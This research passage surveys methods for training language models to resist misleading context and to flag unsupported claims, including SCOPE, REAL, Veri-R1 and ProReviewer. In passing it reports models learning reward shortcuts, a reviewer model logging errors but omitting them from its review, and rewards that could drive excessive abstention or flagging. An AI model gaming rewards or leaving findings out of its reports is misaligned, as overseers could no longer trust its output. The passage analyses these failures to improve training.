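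In signal detection terms, the length penalty mostly changed the criterion, or how readily the model reported a problem. CriticGPT also wrote more complete critiques than ChatGPT and invented fewer problems, so training seems to have improved sensitivity, the ability to tell real problems from false ones, as well.

Both projects looked for mistakes in a model's or person's response to a task, not for overclaims in the source itself.

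### SCOPE: training on good and bad hints together

A model that learns only from misleading sources may learn to distrust all sources. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* and proposed a remedy called SCOPE.

They first built a benchmark, MIST, with 1,000 questions on mathematics, science, everyday reasoning and workplace rules. Each question appears in four versions that differ only in the added context. One question asks for the fuel cost of driving to a town 200 km away and back, in a car that uses 6 litres per 100 km, with fuel at $2 a litre. The answer is $48.

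| Version | Added context |
|---|---|
| Clean | None |
| Misleading | The official answer key gives 24 |
| Correct | The official answer key gives 48 |
| Irrelevant | The answer key leaves this entry blank |

The misleading key is plausible because $24 is the cost of driving one way. The main score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without a hint but gets wrong with a misleading one. Even strong recent models made this mistake, at rates of 10.5% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

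For training, Sun and colleagues used 5,000 other questions and the following steps:

1. Write each question in the same four versions.
2. Run the untrained model on the misleading version. If it follows the hint to a wrong answer, save the whole response as the rejected one.
3. Save the model's own correct response to the clean version as the preferred one. If it has no usable correct response, give it a private note to help it find the answer, and discard any response that mentions the note.
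4. Attach the same two responses to all four versions, and train the model to favour the correct response every time.

The last step uses DPO. Let z be the question with its context, r⁺ the preferred response and r⁻ the rejected one. The model being trained gives a response the probability π(r | z), and a frozen copy of the original model gives it π₀(r | z). The score of a response is how much more likely training has made it:

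s(r) = β log [π(r | z) / π₀(r | z)]

The loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

loss = −log σ(s(r⁺) − s(r⁻))

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, controls how strongly a change in probability counts. Before training, both scores are 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the correct response and halves that of the wrong one, the loss falls to 0.626. SCOPE gives the four versions equal weight:

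total loss = ¼ (misleading + clean + correct + irrelevant)

The table compares this with three alternatives. One is a prompt warning that outside context may be unreliable. Another is plain fine-tuning on the preferred responses in all four versions, without the rejected ones. The third is DPO on only the misleading versions. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | No hint | Misleading hint | Correct hint | Right answers turned wrong |
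|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 35.0 |
| With a warning | 92.8 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 18.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 93.4 | 81.0 | 96.7 | 17.4 |
| DPO on misleading hints | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 19.1 |
| SCOPE | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 31.5 |
| With a warning | 69.0 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 21.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 67.5 | 61.7 | 73.5 | 20.4 |
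| DPO on misleading hints | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 23.3 |
| SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 20.6 |

After training on misleading hints alone, Llama scored 56.4% with a correct hint, compared with 70.9% with no hint. It had apparently learned to avoid whatever answer the context suggested. A test with only clean and misleading versions would have made this training look successful. The same training harmed Qwen much less.

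SCOPE's advantage over the simpler methods is modest on Qwen, where a warning in the prompt achieved most of the improvement. On Llama, plain fine-tuning reduced the main error as much as SCOPE did, but it lowered accuracy with correct hints by 5 points, whereas SCOPE raised it slightly. Sun and colleagues trained each version once, so small differences may not replicate. Their conclusion that SCOPE "roughly halves" the error on two model families is too strong, because the error fell by 53% on Qwen but by only 35% on Llama.

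In a further test on Qwen, training worked less well when the researchers matched questions and contexts at random. The model then changed 23.6% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 16.3% under the full method. SCOPE also helped with official-looking sources, which had misled the model most. Wrong answer keys led Qwen to abandon 61% of its right answers before training and 30% afterwards.

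#### What SCOPE does not teach

The preferred response is the same in all four versions, so a model could satisfy every training pair by ignoring the context and solving the problem itself. The trained models didn't ignore the context entirely. Llama still scored 8 points higher with a correct hint than without one, about the same benefit as before training. But the training didn't require it to judge whether a hint was good.

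The hints are also short statements of an answer, which the model can check by doing the sum. A reader of the fulvestrant abstract can't work out the right conclusion independently, and has to decide whether the reported interval justifies the reported conclusion. Because the right reply depends on the interval, training for selective criticism needs pairs in which the preferred response changes with the evidence.

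### REAL: training on texts with the evidence removed

The REAL method, from Deng and colleagues, does change the preferred response. It grew out of their Fact-Ablated Evaluation, which deletes the sentences a model cites and checks whether its verdict changes. For each claim c, REAL uses two inputs. The first is the full text S, with the correct label l and the evidence sentences E as the target. The second is the text without those sentences, with "not enough information" and no evidence as the target. The loss adds the two:

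loss = −log P(l, E | c, S) − log P(not enough information, no evidence | c, S without E)

The model can reduce the first term only by finding the evidence and reaching the right verdict, and the second only by withdrawing that verdict when the evidence is no longer present.

This works only if deletion removes all the evidence. FEVER's annotators marked enough sentences to justify each label, but not every sentence that could justify it. So Deng and colleagues had three other models search each text for more evidence, and added the sentences that most of the models chose.

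They trained Llama 3.1 8B on FEVER and tested it on four datasets. The table compares REAL with ordinary fine-tuning on the same claims. "Surviving" is the share of the original accuracy that remained after one deletion, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, REAL | Surviving, ordinary | Surviving, REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96% | 96% | 89% | 1% |
| SciFact | 90% | 89% | 90% | 8% |
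| Climate-FEVER | 84% | 75% | 96% | 4% |
| Check-COVID | 88% | 89% | 91% | 7% |

The change is large, and it carried over to scientific claims the model had not trained on. The researchers state that it did not reduce accuracy, which is true relative to the untrained model, but on Climate-FEVER the REAL model was almost 10 points less accurate than the ordinarily fine-tuned one. Part of this loss may be desirable. The ordinary model kept 96% of its accuracy there without the evidence, so it was probably answering many questions from memory.

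The researchers left out FEVER's own "not enough information" claims, so all the examples of missing evidence were made by deleting evidence from a text. The results therefore don't show how well the model recognises a text that never contained the evidence.

REAL also teaches a different skill from criticism. It trains a model to abstain when evidence is missing. The fulvestrant abstract does contain evidence, but that evidence is too weak to support its conclusion. A model trained with REAL might accept the abstract's concluding sentence as evidence. Without that sentence, the model might correctly abstain, but it would not have criticised the abstract.

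### Rewards for the right reasons

SCOPE and REAL train on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and learns to favour those that receive a higher reward, so the design of the reward determines what it learns.

#### Paying for evidence as well as verdicts

He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained two 3-billion-parameter models to check claims by searching a collection of texts up to three times. The reward is:

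reward = label × validity + evidence + format

A correct label scores 2 and an incorrect one scores 0. The evidence score is the number of sentences that the model and the annotators both chose, divided by the number that either chose. The format score is 1 if the model followed the required layout. For a claim that is truly supported or refuted, the validity score is 1 if the model cited all the annotators' evidence, 0.5 if it cited more than half, and 0 otherwise. For claims with too little information to judge, the validity score is always 1.

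Suppose that a claim is supported by two sentences together:

| What the model returns | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right label, both sentences | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| Right label, both sentences and an irrelevant one | 2 + 0.67 + 1 = 3.67 |
| Wrong label, both sentences | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Right label, one of the two sentences | 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |

A lucky guess therefore earns less than a wrong verdict based on the right evidence.

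Both evidence terms seem to matter. Without the evidence score, Qwen2.5-3B improved at choosing evidence for about 40 training steps, then got worse. Without the validity term, it became much less likely to find all the evidence after 60 steps, which the researchers interpret as the model learning a shortcut.

On FEVER, the share of claims for which Qwen got both the label and the evidence exactly right rose from 19% to 49%. Accuracy on the label alone rose only from 63% to 70%, so the model mainly learned to justify its verdicts. On SciFact, the corresponding joint score rose from 23% to 39%, but the gains were uneven:

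| True label in SciFact | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 2% | 11% |
| Contradicted | 3% | 15% |
| Not enough information | 64% | 90% |

This pattern partly reflects the scoring, which is more lenient about evidence for the third label. The reward may also encourage abstention, because a model that is unsure it has found all the evidence risks losing the label points if it chooses either of the other two labels. A similar reward for criticism could train a model to say "the evidence is unclear" too often.

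The researchers also removed about 30% of the examples, keeping only those that GPT-4o answered perfectly. This avoids training on wrong labels but probably removes many borderline cases.

#### When most sentences are sound

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, trained a model to judge answers from a search engine, so that its judgements could serve as rewards for another model. For each sentence in an answer, the trained model decides whether the supporting documents agree, explains its reasoning, and then decides whether the sentence is correct. In the paper's example, a document says that *1984* was published in 1949, and an answer says that Orwell wrote it in 1949. The answer seems to match the document but is wrong, because Orwell wrote the novel in 1948.

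Annotators labelled 93,322 sentences, and 87% were correct. That creates the opposite temptation to the one that makes critics flag everything, since a judge can do well here by approving every sentence. After training on examples, the researchers tried three rewards:

| Training | F1 on incorrect sentences | Picking out the worst answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness | Worse than examples alone | Worse |
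| Also a reward for judging agreement with the documents | Worse | Better |
| Also an extra reward for catching incorrect sentences, and a penalty for missing them | Better | Better |

Reinforcement learning was worthwhile on both measures only with the extra reward. Even then, F1 on incorrect sentences, which balances catching them against false alarms, rose slightly, from 0.338 to 0.345. F1 on correct sentences hardly changed, so the judge did not become noticeably more prone to marking sentences as incorrect, but it was still poor at finding errors.

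A developer training a summariser would face the same imbalance if most sources were sound. Rewarding the model more for catching rare mismatches would shift its threshold for flagging, so the developer would have to set that threshold by weighing the harm of misses against the harm of false alarms.

This judge also uses its own knowledge to decide whether a sentence is true. It learns that a document can be wrong, which is useful, but it doesn't learn to check whether the document's evidence supports its conclusion.

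#### Noticing an error and leaving it out

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained a reviewer model that chooses which parts of a paper to read next. It keeps a log of claims, questions and notes, and marks each claim as supported, weak, invalid or still to be checked. For example, if the introduction claims "robustness across domains" but the experiments cover only one, the model records the gap in the log. Every strength and weakness in the final review must cite a log entry.

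The model was first trained to imitate a much larger model, then trained with reinforcement learning. It was rewarded for taking valid actions, writing a complete review, showing technical depth, tying its criticism to the paper's content, and giving an overall score close to the human reviewers' average, but not for finding known errors.

ProReviewer, which has 8 billion parameters, found 27% of the errors in 115 papers from Dycke and Gurevych's damaged set. The best competing system, built on a model with 397 billion parameters, found 21%, a difference of about seven papers. The log and the way of reading probably helped more than the reward did, since another reviewer with the same base model, training stages and reward functions found 17%.

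In some of the failures, the trained ProReviewer recorded the error in its log but left it out of the review, perhaps because no part of the reward depended on carrying serious findings from one to the other. The log makes this failure easy to see, and a developer could try penalising a review that omits a claim marked as invalid.

Two people also checked 120 points from ProReviewer's reviews of other papers. The log supported 98% of the points, and 87% of the cited log entries matched the paper. Many of the mistakes came from misread tables. This check is useful for detecting invented criticism, but it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, because the points included strengths and nobody counted the sound claims that the model criticised.

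One part of the reward would be harmful for training a summariser. A review counts as complete only if it names at least one weakness, so a model that finds nothing wrong loses a quarter of that part. Peer reviewers can nearly always name a weakness, but a summariser has to be able to report on a sound article without naming one.

### Models trained to rate overstatement

The experiments closest to this task train a model to rate claims. *RIGOURATE*, by James and colleagues, fine-tuned models to score how far a claim in a machine-learning paper exceeds the paper's own evidence. The training set had 6,449 claims from 536 papers. It included about 160,000 scores because the researchers kept every rating instead of averaging them, so the model could learn that some claims are debatable.

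Showing the rating models a peer review of the paper raised the overstatement score in 51% of cases and lowered it in 33%. The average rise was only 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reviews mostly raised low scores and slightly lowered high ones, so they didn't simply make the rating models harsher on every paper.

An earlier approach rates how strongly a finding is worded in two texts, such as a paper and a news story, and reports which wording is stronger. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) does this with a model trained on 4,500 findings labelled for the strength of their claims and 200 pairs labelled for exaggeration. Like the press-release studies, it misses an overclaim that appears in both texts.

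Neither model writes summaries. A developer could use either to supply labels or rewards, but none of the experiments described here trained a model to summarise a whole article and flag only its unsupported conclusions.

### A training set for whole articles

Such a training set could combine the useful parts of these methods. The main requirement, which SCOPE doesn't meet, is that the same conclusion should deserve a flag in one article and acceptance in another. Causal claims are a good place to start, because no existing dataset covers them well. The example below uses a survey on phones and sleep and a large experiment in which people randomly assigned to give up their phones at night slept clearly better.

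| Headline claim | Article about the survey | Article about the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Using a phone late at night worsens sleep | Flag | Accept |
| The study cannot show whether phones affect sleep | Accept | Flag |

For each of the four articles, the training set would contain a plain summary that reports the claim and a second summary that adds a specific flag. The summary with the flag would be preferred for two of the articles, and the plain summary for the other two.

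With DPO, this arrangement gives a model no reason to become suspicious of everything. Suppose that training shifts the model towards flagging by the same amount, x, in all four cells. The loss is −log σ(x) where the flag is right and −log σ(−x) where it is wrong, so the average is:

½ [log(1 + e⁻ˣ) + log(1 + eˣ)]

This is smallest when x is 0, where it equals 0.693, the loss before training. A shift of 2 in either direction raises it to 1.13. The model can reduce the loss only by treating the cells differently, which means comparing the claim with the study. In SCOPE, by contrast, favouring one response everywhere reduces the loss in all four versions.

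A developer could build the set as follows:

1. Write an evidence sheet for each study that lists its design, its results and what it did not test.
2. Have experts judge each claim against the sheet. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) has a suitable set of labels, written for a model that judges computer science papers: supported, overstated, contradicted, and interpretation that the results neither confirm nor refute. Its instructions also rule out treating an author's repetition of a judgement as evidence for it, which would stop the fulvestrant conclusion from supporting itself.
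3. Write the four articles, keeping length and tone as similar as possible. Include some conclusions that models tend to believe and some that they tend to doubt, in every cell.
4. Write the plain and flagged summaries, along with worse alternatives. These should include a summary that silently tones the claim down, one that reverses it and one that ends with a vague caution.
5. Train on the preferences, and perhaps continue with reinforcement learning that gives credit for a flag only if it cites the right evidence.

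Very limited evidence supports listing what a study did not test. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a checker that writes this list before examining a paper's claims. It caught four of the five errors that people had found in five papers, compared with three for the previous version, and flagged fewer acceptable sentences. But the researchers wrote the new rules after seeing which sentences people had objected to, so the result needs repeating on other papers.

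The next table separates what experiments have tested from what remains conjecture.

| Part of the proposal | What researchers have tested | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Training on matched versions together | SCOPE kept the benefit of good hints in two small models | That it works when the right reply depends on the evidence |
| Changing the evidence under a fixed claim | REAL made verdicts depend on whether the evidence was present | That models can learn to weigh stronger and weaker results |
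| Giving credit only for the right evidence | Veri-R1 chose evidence better with this reward | That it prevents vague or unfair flags in a summary |
| Adding weight to rare errors | The judge by Ma and colleagues improved slightly | Which weight suits each kind of reader |
| Preferring open flags to silent changes | Zahraei and colleagues found that existing preference training can do the opposite | That different preference pairs would reverse this |

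The model might learn to rely on clues in the four articles that have nothing to do with the evidence, such as flagging every causal claim near the word "survey". That rule would often be right for claims about phones and sleep, but it wouldn't help the model notice a misread P value. A fair test would therefore use kinds of mismatch that were left out of training. For example, the developer could train the model on causal claims and samples that are too narrow, then test it on claims that two treatments are equivalent because a trial found no significant difference. If the model flags those claims but accepts ones supported by a proper non-inferiority test, it has probably learned something more general than a list of suspicious words.

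Training on this set could also make a model flag too many ordinary sources, because half of the set's articles should be flagged. Adding unaltered articles that experts have checked, in realistic proportions, could correct this.

Training a small model would probably take little computing. SCOPE used 1,393 questions for Qwen and 2,360 for Llama, and most runs took about three hours on eight processors. Training on whole articles would take more computing because they are longer, but most of the cost would be paying experts to decide what each study shows.
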